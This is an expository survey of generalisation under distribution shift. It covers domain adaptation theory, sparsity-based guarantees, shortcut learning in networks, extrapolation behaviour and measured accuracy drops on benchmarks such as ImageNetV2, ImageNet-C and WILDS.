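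Reducing *d* does not always help either. Developers sometimes train a network so that its internal features have the same distribution under *P* and *Q*. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, by Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, gives a counterexample in which the features match and the training error is low, but the network still fails on *Q*. For instance, a network could give test dogs the same features as training cats and test cats the same features as training dogs, so that the two sets of features match but every prediction on the test data is wrong.

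### When no amount of training data is enough

Zhao gives a short proof that any guarantee needs some assumption about how *P* and *Q* are related. Suppose half of the test photographs are infrared and the training data contain none. Consider two rules that agree on ordinary photographs and give opposite labels to every infrared one. The training data are the same under both rules, however many photographs they contain, so a learner produces the same network in either case. Each infrared prediction is wrong under one rule or the other, so the two error rates under *Q* add up to at least 50 per cent, and one of them must be at least 25 per cent.

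In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) examined which assumptions are enough for a learner to predict well on *Q* when it has labelled data from *P* but only unlabelled data from *Q*. They considered three assumptions: the inputs are similar, some function in *H* has a low error on both distributions, and the labelling rule is the same (covariate shift). The additive bound relies on the first two. The paper proves that covariate shift cannot replace either of them.

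The infrared photographs show why similar inputs matter. In that example, the labelling rule is the same in training and testing, and *H* can contain both possible rules, but the inputs differ.

Even when the labelling rule is fixed and the inputs are similar, there may be no guarantee. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and *H* consists of thresholds, which give one label below some number and the other above it. *P* produces only even numbers, all labelled "cat", and *Q* produces only odd numbers. Two thresholds disagree on a stretch of consecutive numbers, which contains almost equal shares of the even and the odd numbers, so *d* is close to zero. Yet the fixed rule could be "everything is a cat" or "even numbers are cats and odd numbers are dogs", and the available data are consistent with both. Under the second rule, λ is about 1.

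*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) accordingly calls similar inputs and a small λ both necessary and sufficient. They are necessary in the sense that the theorems rule out a guarantee from the remaining assumptions alone. A network does not always fail without them, and a different assumption might still give a guarantee.

Even a good weight ratio may not be enough. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, studied learners that know a simple class containing a perfect function for *Q*, where the labelling rule is the same and the weight ratio is at least 1/2. In the worst case, the learner needs at least

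$$\sqrt{(1-2(\varepsilon+\delta))\,|X|}$$

examples in total, labelled and unlabelled, where |*X*| is the number of possible inputs. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, with ε and δ both 0.05, this is about 10^118. The class has a VC dimension of only 1. If the same function were also perfect on *P*, about 2,900 examples would be enough by the weight-ratio argument.

The difference is what the learner knows about *P*. A function that is correct on all of *Q* may be wrong on much of *P*, so the training labels can be misleading unless the learner can tell which inputs also occur in *Q*. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) argues that people have drawn too strong a conclusion from this result. The problem used in the proof is hard to learn even without a shift, so the proof does not show that a shift makes an otherwise learnable problem hard. This correction is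 fair and consistent with the weight-ratio theorem, which assumes a class that works on *P*.

Unlabelled test data can help in these harder cases. Ben-David and Urner describe settings in which most of the very large sample can be unlabelled, and the number of labels needed falls to the usual amount for the class. According to *Domain adaptation* (2012), which introduced the weight ratio, test data are sometimes indispensable if the final classifier has to be of a particular simple kind. Suppose a classifier has to be small enough for a cheap camera, and can do well on either day or night photographs but not both. Developers can't choose the better option without knowing what proportion of the photographs in *Q* show night scenes.

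If labels vary smoothly, a guarantee is also possible for labelling each test case like its nearest training example. Specifically, Ben-David's guarantee assumes a positive weight ratio, an unchanged labelling rule, and class boundaries that mostly run through sparsely populated regions. But the part of the error that depends on the number of training examples, *m*, shrinks only as $m^{-1/(n+1)}$, where *n* is the number of measurements. With ten measurements, halving that part takes about 2,000 times as many examples, so the curse of dimensionality remains.

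### The red pixel and grue

These bounds can be vacuous even when nobody would expect a failure. Aaronson and colleagues imagine training photographs of cats and dogs in which the top-left pixel always happens to be red. In the test photographs it is yellow. Two rules fit the training data perfectly:

- answer "cat" if the photograph shows a cat;
- answer "cat" if exactly one of two things is true: the photograph shows a cat, or the corner pixel is yellow.

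The second rule is the exclusive or (XOR) of "cat" and "yellow pixel". It is almost as easy for a neural network to represent as the first, but it gets every test photograph wrong.

The set of photographs with a yellow corner pixel has probability 0 under *P* and 1 under *Q*, so the weight ratio is zero. If *H* contains both rules, ½*d* is at its maximum of 1, because the rules agree on all training photographs and disagree on all test photographs. Both bounds are correct, because the training data don't exclude the XOR rule. To explain why a network might still get the test photographs right, a theory has to take into account which of the fitting rules the learner prefers. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues investigate such preferences experimentally in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* by training networks on logical functions and testing them on a part of the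 input space excluded from training.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the same problem in 1946. In Aaronson and colleagues' version, "grue" means green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two predict different colours for emeralds in 2031. The date is like the corner pixel because it has had the same value (before 2030) in every observation so far.

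Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the language. In English, "green" seems simpler because its definition does not mention a date. But let "bleen" mean blue until 2030 and green afterwards. For people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic words, "green" would mean "grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards", so its definition would be the one that mentions a date. A preference for simple rules therefore works only once something has settled which properties count as basic.

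### A guarantee for rules that use few features

Aaronson and colleagues settle this by assuming that inputs arrive already divided into features, much as people receive sights and sounds through separate senses. They prefer sparse rules, which depend on as few features as possible. Suppose an object has two features, the date and whether it is an emerald or a sapphire, and the task is to predict whether it is green or blue. The rule "emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" uses one feature. The grue version also uses the date, so the learner prefers the ordinary rule.

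Let each input have *n* features, and call a rule *k*-sparse if it depends on at most *k* of them. Let $d_k$ be the VC dimension of the rules available once the *k* features are fixed. The theorem assumes that the true rule *f* is *k*-sparse and requires

$$m\ge C\,\frac{d_k+k\log n}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon}$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, every *k*-sparse rule *h* that fits the sample then has error at most ε under every *Q* that matches *P* on the features that *f* and *h* use. There are at most 2*k* such features, and *Q* can differ from *P* in any way on the rest. The proof has three steps.

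1. There are at most $n^k$ ways to choose *k* features. Combining that many classes of VC dimension $d_k$ gives a class of VC dimension at most $4d_k+10k\ln n$.
2. The ordinary VC bound for this larger class ensures that *h* probably has an error of at most ε under *P*.
3. Whether *h* and *f* agree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. *P* and *Q* match on those features, so *h* and *f* disagree equally often under both.

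Searching for the right features requires relatively little data. If only ten of a million features matter and the boundary through those ten is flat, the explicit version of the VC bound requires about 12 million examples for 1 per cent error, compared with about 8 billion for a flat boundary through all million features.

*P* and *Q* need not match exactly on the relevant features either. If the weight ratio on those features alone is at least *r*, the theorem still holds with *r*ε in place of ε. This ratio can be much larger than the ratio over all the features, because small changes accumulate over many features. Suppose that 1,000 independent yes-or-no features are each "yes" half the time in training and 60 per cent of the time in testing. About half of test cases have at least 600 yeses, but only about one in seven billion training cases do, so the weight ratio over all the features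 is tiny. If the two rules use only five of the features, the weight ratio on those five is at least 0.4. A version for noisy labels guarantees an error of at most (opt + λ)/*r* + ε, where opt is the lowest training error in the class and λ is the combined error from the additive bound.

*The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in LLMs* reaches the related conclusion that an idealised kind of transformer can handle texts longer than those in its training data if each token depends on a small, fixed number of earlier ones.

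### How realistic the assumptions are

The theorem solves Goodman's grue problem only if the features are given. If the second feature were "emerald before 2030 or sapphire afterwards", the grue rule would use one feature and the ordinary rule would need two. Taking the features as given is reasonable for census records, with columns such as age and occupation. It is harder to justify for pixels, because no small set of pixels determines whether a photograph shows a cat.

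Aaronson and colleagues partly address this by extending the theorem to rules that depend on *k* weighted sums of the inputs, like the sums in a network's first layer. *P* and *Q* then need to match only on the sums that the two rules use. However, the sample has to grow in proportion to *n* instead of its logarithm. A few weighted sums of pixels also seem unlikely to be enough to recognise a cat that can appear anywhere in the picture. A network builds more useful features in its later layers, but it learns them from the training data, and the theorem doesn't ensure that they don't depend on the corner pixel.

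The learner also has to find a sparse rule. In the pixel example, suppose one feature indicates whether the animal is a cat. The XOR rule then uses two features, so a learner that allows two can still choose it. The theorem covers that rule only for test distributions that match *P* on the pixel as well as the cat feature, and the test distribution in this example doesn't. Trying every set of ten features out of a million would mean checking about 10^53 sets, and Aaronson and colleagues leave practical algorithms for finding the relevant weighted sums as an open problem.

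Sparsity can't help if the wrong rule is as sparse as the right one. Suppose that in training every cat is on a sofa and every dog is on grass, while in testing it is the other way round. "Cat" and "sofa" are each a single feature, both fit the training data perfectly, and a learner that chose "sofa" would get every test case wrong. The theorem gives no guarantee here, since *P* and *Q* differ in how often the two features occur together. Checking each feature separately would not reveal this if half of the photographs showed cats and half showed sofas in both distributions.

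### A check on census data

Aaronson and colleagues tested whether sparse rules transfer better in practice by predicting which people earned more than $50,000 a year, using the 2024 American Community Survey. They trained on California and tested on Texas. After keeping only the 30 most common occupations, they had 81,451 Californians and 58,797 Texans. Each record had 711 columns, 287 of them from the standard set of features for predicting income.

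They used logistic regression, which takes a single weighted sum of the columns, with a penalty on the total size of the weights. A strong penalty sets most weights to exactly zero. They tried 17 strengths, repeating each with five random splits of the Californian data. These are some of the average results, with the accuracy averaged equally over the two income groups:

| Columns with nonzero weight | Held-out Californians | Texans | Difference (points) |
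|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.45% | 81.72% | 0.73 |
| 102 | 87.54% | 86.81% | 0.73 |
| 449 | 87.73% | 86.24% | 1.49 |
| 604 | 87.72% | 85.42% | 2.30 |
| 672 | 87.67% | 82.89% | 4.78 |
| 702 | 87.63% | 77.29% | 10.34 |

Accuracy in Texas was highest with about 102 columns. Beyond that, it fell by almost 10 points while accuracy in California stayed within 0.2 points, so held-out data from *P* gave almost no sign of this drop. Still, developers who had chosen the model with the best Californian accuracy would have used 449 columns and lost only about 0.6 points in Texas.

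Models with more columns also tended to include columns whose distributions differed more between the states, as the theory suggests. But Aaronson and colleagues compared each column's distribution separately, whereas the theorem requires the joint distribution of the relevant columns to match, and nobody knows which columns the true rule uses. They therefore describe the result as an association.

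The number of columns probably explains only part of the fall in accuracy for Texas. Between the last two rows of the table, the number of columns rose by only 30, but accuracy for Texas fell by more than five points. Weakening the penalty also lets the weights grow, and a large weight on a column that is rare in California could reduce accuracy considerably if that column is common in Texas. Testing this would require varying the number of columns and the size of the weights separately.

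## Why networks learn rules that fail on new data

Suppose most cows in a training set stand on grass and most camels stand on sand. A network can lower its loss partly by using the background to tell them apart, but its accuracy will then fall sharply on photographs of cows in deserts and camels in meadows. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in other settings, as the background does here, is called a shortcut or spurious correlation.

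When several rules fit the training data equally well, the rule that gradient descent finds depends on where the parameters start, which features reduce the loss fastest, and how large the weights must become to fit every example.

### When the background adds information

Shortcuts are easiest to explain when the proper evidence leaves the label uncertain, because the background then adds information and the most accurate rule under *P* uses it. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech and colleagues (2018) found that a network trained to detect pneumonia could also identify which hospital an X-ray came from. Knowing the hospital helps predict the label whenever pneumonia is more common at one hospital than at another.

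Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of X-rays from two hospitals, and 40 per cent of patients at the first and 2 per cent at the second have pneumonia. A rule based only on the hospital would give a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it about 79 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Within either hospital, it would do no better than guessing. Testing the rule on held-out X-rays from the same two hospitals would not reveal the problem.

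### Geometric skew

This explanation does not work for cows and camels, since the animal alone is enough to determine the label. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why networks still use the background in such cases. They studied tasks that should be easy. The animal always determines the label, and the mix of animals is the same in training and testing. The background has only two possible values and, within a species, is unrelated to the individual animal. The classifier also receives the animal and background features separately, so it doesn't have to disentangle them.

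Linear classifiers failed even on such tasks. In one experiment, the classifier had to separate the first five handwritten digits from the last five, and each image came with an extra number that represented the background. Nagarajan and colleagues varied the share of training images in which the background matched the label, from 50 to 100 per cent, and then made the two mismatch in every test image. The more often they had matched in training, the lower the test accuracy.

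The cause called geometric skew comes from the tendency of training to favour small weights. When a linear classifier can fit all its training data, gradient descent on the usual losses gradually approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 in the right direction.

Suppose a classifier uses two features to label animals, with positive scores meaning "cow" and negative scores meaning "camel". The animal feature is +1 for a cow in plain view and +0.2 for a partly hidden cow, and −1 and −0.2 for the corresponding camels. The background feature is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Partly hidden animals are rare, and the few in the training set all happen to be on their usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels.

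| Rule | Weight on animal | Weight on background | Overall size of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal only | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Max-margin | 1.67 | 0.67 | 1.8 |

Both rules label every training example correctly. The first rule needs a weight of 5 to raise the score of a partly hidden cow from 0.2 to 1. The second rule gets most of that cow's score from the grass. Under this rule, a cow in plain view on sand still scores 1.67 − 0.67 = 1, but a partly hidden cow on sand scores 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33 and is labelled a camel.

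The animal-only rule is expensive because it has to fit the hardest animals in the large groups. The small groups, cows on sand and camels on grass, are easier to fit because they contain fewer hard cases. In general, let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest weights that classify every training example with a score of at least 1 using the animal only, and let $w_{\min}$ be the smallest that do so for the small groups. With *r* as the ratio of their sizes, $\|w_{\min}\|/\|w_{\text{all}}\|$, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the max-margin classifier's weight on the background satisfies

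$$1-2\sqrt{r}\;\le\; w_{\text{background}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{r}-1$$

when the background is +1 or −1. If *r* is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8. Changing a cow's background from grass to sand lowers its score by twice the weight, so a cow that scored 1 in training would score −0.6 or less. As the small groups grow, *r* approaches 1, the upper limit approaches zero, and the classifier stops using the background.

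The theorem matters in practice only if fitting a larger sample requires larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues found that it does for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They suspect this is because larger samples contain rarer and harder examples, but they did not prove it.

Nagarajan and colleagues also found related failures in ResNets, a widely used kind of convolutional network. In one experiment, they added a coloured line to CIFAR-10 images. The line's colour matched the class in training but not in testing, and accuracy fell by at least about 10 per cent on the test images. In another experiment, most training photographs of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a minority had a green one, regardless of the animal. Accuracy fell by at least about 20 per cent when every test photograph was green. The tint did not predict the label, so checking the training data for a correlation between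 the two would have missed the problem. They traced the failure to a less visible correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels.

### Statistical skew

If no animals are partly hidden, every cow has an animal feature of +1 and every camel −1, so the max-margin classifier puts a weight of 1 on the animal and 0 on the background. But Nagarajan and colleagues found that gradient descent still gave the background substantial weight after long training. They attribute this to statistical skew, which arises because more training examples show an animal on its usual background than on the other one.

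Let *c* be the share of training animals on their usual background, and let *a* and *b* be the weights the network gives to the animal and the background. Animals on their usual background score *a* + *b* towards the correct label, and the others score *a* − *b*. Training minimises the exponential loss, $e^{-\text{score}}$, which behaves much like cross-entropy here.

1. At the start, every example has the same loss and pulls equally hard on the weights. The usual backgrounds outnumber the others, so *b* grows 2*c* − 1 times as fast as *a*. For *c* = 0.9, that is 0.8 times as fast.
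2. The common examples soon have a low loss and pull less. The rare ones pull *b* the other way, and the two balance when *b* reaches ½ ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)), or about 1.1 for *c* = 0.9.
3. From then on, the background loses influence only because *a* keeps growing. But the gradients shrink as the loss falls, so *a* grows only with the logarithm of training time.

Solving the equations for weights that start at zero gives the exact ratio after training time *t* (the number of steps times their size):

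$$\frac{b}{a}=\frac{\ln(1+2ct)-\ln(1+2(1-c)t)}{\ln(1+2ct)+\ln(1+2(1-c)t)}$$

| Share on usual background | *t* = 1 | *t* = 100 | *t* = 1,000 | *t* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.19 |

At 90 per cent, halving the ratio reached at *t* = 1,000 requires training until about *t* = 600,000. A ratio below 1 is harmless as long as the animals in later photographs are as clear as those in training. But at a ratio of 0.66, sand only 1.6 times as vivid as in the training photographs would outweigh a clearly visible cow. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the ratio also shrinks in proportion to 1/ln *t* in their wider class of easy tasks, and that it shrinks more slowly when the background matches the label more often.

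To isolate this effect in neural networks, they made two copies of each image, one with a background that matched its label and one with a background that didn't. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates do not change which weights are needed to fit the data, so they add no geometric skew. The networks trained on the duplicated data still relied more on the background, for both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

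Nagarajan and colleagues also proved that linear classifiers on these easy tasks do not keep relying on the background when the training data has neither skew. They do not claim this for deep networks on real photographs, which can also fail in other ways.

### The preference for simple features

Networks may also learn the shortcut because it is often easier to learn. The average colour of a photograph is mostly enough to separate grass from sand, while recognising a cow requires combining edges that change with its pose and distance. Gradient descent tends to learn the simpler feature early. Once that feature predicts most labels confidently, learning the cow's shape would reduce the training loss only slightly.

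The same preference probably helps networks generalise within *P*. It may also help under shift, as when a network ignores the corner pixel in the red-pixel example, but it does harm when the simpler feature is the one that changes.

Nagarajan and colleagues argue that the two skews are more fundamental causes than simplicity, because in their tasks the animal feature is as simple as the background and more reliable. This is a fair argument that simplicity is not the only cause. But in ordinary photographs the background is often both simpler to detect and unevenly distributed, so it is hard to tell how much each cause contributes.

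### When training does not settle the choice

Sometimes the data and training method don't determine which rule a network learns, and the outcome depends on the random starting parameters. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained the same system several times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and other random choices. The models did about equally well on ordinary held-out data but differed on tests with shifted inputs. This happened in several fields, including image recognition, medical imaging and language processing.

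A model with two weights can show how networks learn rules that fail on new data. Suppose that two features both equal the label, +1 or −1, in every training example. The model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results, and training minimises the squared difference from the label. The training loss depends only on the sum of the weights, so each step changes both weights by the same amount. Their sum approaches 1, while the difference between them stays at its random starting value.

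| Seed | Starting weights | Final weights | Accuracy on *P* | Accuracy when the second feature reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 and −0.3 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| B | −0.3 and 0.3 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 100% | 0% |

More training or test examples from *P* would not help, because the features would agree in those too. Developers need some cases where the features disagree, or a reason from outside the data to trust one feature over the other.

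Real networks have many more features and usually show smaller differences between training runs. Even so, a good result under distribution shift in one run may not recur in the next, so developers should test several seeds before attributing an improvement to a new method.

### Texture and shape

Researchers can measure which features an image classifier uses by separating an object's outline from its surface. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) tested networks and people on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a car with the surface of a sofa. When only the outer contour indicated the shape, five leading networks identified the shape in 35 per cent of trials and the texture in 27 per cent, compared with 87 and 56 per cent for people.

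People were told whether to name the shape or the texture, while the networks assigned probabilities to both. Despite this difference, people's score for shape alone was well above the networks' combined score of 61 per cent for shape and texture. The networks were mainly much worse at recognising a shape from its contour, and they did not choose texture more often than shape. Shading that revealed the objects' three-dimensional form reduced their reliance on texture, as did fine-tuning.

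A larger study in the journal *iScience* (September 2026) points the same way. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods, as Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports. They altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories in several ways:

- black silhouettes kept the outline and removed everything inside it;
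- patches of texture, such as fur, had no recognisable outline;
- many small copies of an object filled the picture, which preserved the details but destroyed the overall outline.

No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions, and every network did worse than people when shown only silhouettes. This is strong evidence that networks and people differ in ability, but weaker evidence of why. People have seen plenty of shadows and silhouettes, while very few training photographs resemble a solid black cat. A network might therefore fail on silhouettes because they are unfamiliar, even if it uses shape in ordinary photographs.

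Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that architecture causes texture bias in purely feed-forward convolutional networks, where information passes through the layers in only one direction, and that more data or augmentation will not fix the bias. Convolutional layers combine nearby pixels first, which makes texture easy to detect, but the effect of fine-tuning suggests that training data matter too. Replacing convolution with another existing design does not appear to be enough either, because the *iScience* study included many designs and none matched people on silhouettes.

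Researchers can also check whether a network uses different features on new data. In *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated how much each channel (the output of one learned filter) contributed to the score for an image's true label. They compared each test image's contributions with the average contributions for training images of the same class. On CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, this difference rose almost in proportion to the generalisation gap, with correlations nearly always above 0.8.

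This supports the idea that networks fail when the features they relied on in training no longer respond in the same way, but it doesn't establish which change causes which. Some of the correlation may come from the method, because the contributions add up to roughly the true label's score, which tends to be low when the network gets an image wrong.

### An agent that runs past the coin

Shortcuts can also affect what a system does over a sequence of actions. In reinforcement learning, a network (the agent) chooses actions, and training makes actions that lead to reward more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. The agent runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies, and receives a reward for reaching a coin.

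Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. Getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end therefore earned the same reward, however many levels the agents played. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided obstacles and enemies skilfully, but they generally ran to the end of the level and often passed the coin on the way.

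The agents could still move skilfully through the new levels because the obstacles worked as before, but the behaviour that had led them to the coin no longer worked. An average score would combine these two results. A network that mislabels a cow on sand makes one wrong prediction, whereas an agent like this competently carries out a long sequence of actions towards the wrong place.

This may have the same two causes as the errors with the photographs. The end of the level perfectly predicted reward, and moving right was probably easier to learn than finding a coin. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often. As with cows on sand, a few examples in which the two rules give different results can be more useful than many in which they give the same result.

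### Inputs far from all the training data

In all these cases, the new inputs still contain familiar features, such as grass, fur or the end of a level. When inputs lie far outside the range of the training data, the form of the network has more influence on its predictions.

Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A plain network of weighted sums and ReLUs computes a function made up of a finite number of linear pieces. Along a straight line away from the training data, the units eventually stop switching on or off, and from there the output changes at a constant rate.

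Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that trained ReLU networks tend to become nearly linear soon after leaving the range of the training data. Suppose such a network learns the curve $y=x^2$ from examples with *x* between −2 and 2. At *x* = 2 the curve has a height of 4 and a slope of 4. If the network continues at that slope, it will predict 36 at *x* = 10, where the right answer is 100. More examples between −2 and 2 would make the slope at the edge more accurate, but the network would still follow a straight line beyond that range. A straight line gives good predictions if the true relationship is linear and the training examples cover enough directions.

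Straight-line growth in the scores can make a classifier extremely confident in regions where it has had no training examples. With two classes, the softmax formula converts a lead of 2 in the scores into a probability of 88 per cent for the favoured label. If the lead grows to 20 further from the training data, the other label's probability falls to about two in a billion.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2024) reports a different tendency, in which many networks' predictions moved towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was usually close to the best single prediction possible without seeing the input. With cross-entropy loss, that prediction is the frequency of each label in the training data, so a network trained on 70 per cent cats would drift towards a 70 per cent probability of "cat". With squared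 error, it is the average target value in the training data.

One explanation for failures on new data is that unfamiliar inputs often activate the learned features only weakly. As the signal shrinks from layer to layer, the constants added to the weighted sums have more influence on the output. During training, those constants tend to settle near the best prediction the network could make without using the input.

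The two results are compatible because they describe different ways of moving away from the training data. Straight-line growth is more likely when a plain ReLU network receives very large numerical inputs, such as when it forecasts sales for a company a hundred times bigger than any in the training set. Drift towards a constant is more likely with images and text, where the inputs stay within a fixed range but their content becomes unfamiliar or degraded. Many networks for such data also rescale their internal values at each layer, which prevents the scores from growing without limit. However, some networks do not drift and remain confident on unfamiliar or degraded inputs.

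Neither result is much help in predicting how a network will label a photograph of a cow on sand. Sand was common in the training data and strongly activates a feature the network has learned, so the network may label the photograph "camel" with high confidence.

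## Measured performance losses under distribution shift

The bounds for a changed test distribution are usually too loose to predict how much accuracy a network will lose, so researchers measure the drop directly. They take a network trained on *P* and compare its accuracy on held-out examples from *P* with its accuracy on examples from another distribution *Q*. The examples from *Q* range from photographs collected in almost the same way as the training set to X-rays from another country.

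### New test sets built by the original recipe

Recht and colleagues tested one of the mildest possible shifts by repeating the process used to collect the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets. For ImageNet, they took photographs from Flickr, the original source, and from a similar period. They then paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed each class, following the original instructions. The new ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images, and the new CIFAR-10 test set has 2,000.

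Every network did worse on the new images. These are some of the results, all from 2019:

| Model | Accuracy, original test set | Accuracy, new test set | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-10: random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
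| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10: best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |

Later networks gained more on the new images than on the old ones. Each extra point on the original test set came with about 1.1 extra points on ImageNetV2 and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images. They should have gained less on the new images if the losses arose because developers had spent almost ten years choosing whatever scored best on the old test sets.

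Whether better networks are more robust depends on whether we compare absolute or relative increases in error. PNASNet lost fewer percentage points of accuracy than AlexNet, but its error rate rose by 63 per cent, from 17.1 to 27.8 per cent, while AlexNet's rose by 29 per cent.

The more likely cause of the drop is a difference in how people selected the images. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. Accuracy was 2.1 percentage points higher than on the original test set when they used the images that workers had picked most often, and 11.8 points lower when they chose images to match how often workers picked the original ones. The selection method, a detail few developers would think to report, therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points.

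Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching was flawed. With only about ten workers per image, some images got a high score by luck, so the matched set contained harder images than intended. After they corrected for this, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. The networks were therefore mostly failing on harder images, meaning harder for networks, since people did about as well on the new CIFAR-10 images as on the old ones.

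### Corrupted images and unusual viewpoints

ImageNet-C tests a larger and more obvious change. Hendrycks and Dietterich (*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, 2019) applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's test images, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. Networks are not supposed to train on these corruptions, because that would change *P*. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one kind of blur did not generalise to other kinds.

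Some corruptions hide more of the picture than others, so they compare each network with AlexNet. If $E_{s,c}(f)$ is the error rate of network *f* on corruption *c* at severity *s*, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c(f)=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}(f)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}(\text{AlexNet})}$$

ResNet-50's average corruption error was 76.7 per cent relative to AlexNet's, so it made about a quarter fewer mistakes on corrupted images. It also made far fewer on clean images, with an error rate of 23.9 per cent compared with 43.5. If AlexNet got 80 per cent of the corrupted images wrong, ResNet-50 would get about 61 per cent wrong, and corruption would raise each network's error rate by about 37 percentage points. Hendrycks and Dietterich made a similar comparison by subtracting each network's clean error from its corrupted error before taking the ratio. They concluded that networks had become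 more accurate between AlexNet and ResNet without becoming noticeably better at withstanding corruption.

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo et al., 2019) varied the scene instead of the image quality. People photographed household objects in their own homes, with a randomly chosen background, rotation and viewpoint for each picture, so a chair might be lying on its side on a bed. The 50,000 photographs cover 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. Most of the objects are centred and unobstructed, which makes them easier to recognise, but performance on the shared classes was still 40 to 45 per cent lower than on ImageNet. Training on some of the new photographs helped only slightly.

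All these scores are now historical. Networks trained on far more varied images from the web have since done better on these tests.

### Hospitals, camera traps and satellites

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten datasets in which the shift comes from a real application. They argue that artificial tests are not enough, because a network that withstands image corruptions may still fail when the images come from a new source. Three of their datasets show the range:

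| Dataset | Task | Examples | What changes in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Find tumours in tissue images | 455,954 | A hospital that was not in the training data |
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a photograph | 203,029 | New cameras in other places |
| FMoW | Identify land use from satellite images | 523,846 | Later years, scored on the worst region |

In Camelyon17, the training images come from three hospitals and the test images from another. As *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains, a network can learn how a laboratory stains its slides, which is useless or misleading at another hospital. In the satellite data, a network correctly labelled 55.3 per cent of images from the Americas but only 32.8 per cent of those from Africa, although the training data include both regions. An average over all regions would have hidden most of that difference.

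We can't use these datasets to estimate how often a shift reduces performance, because Koh and colleagues deliberately chose ones where it did. They also examined shifts that caused no appreciable loss, such as shifts between places when recognising objects in driving footage, and between users when judging whether reviews were positive. A model trained on data from one set of customers may well lose little performance when deployed to another.

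### Accuracy on the line

The losses in these experiments are large, but many are predictable. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, including convolutional networks, transformers, nearest-neighbour methods and logistic regression. They plotted each model's accuracy on *Q* against its accuracy on *P*, and for many shifts the points lay close to a straight line.

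The axes use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy *a* with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. Going from 98 to 99 per cent halves the number of mistakes, so it should count for more than going from 50 to 51.

These are some of the fits. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on *Q* that the line accounts for.

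| Training data | Test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Another re-collected test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam | New cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

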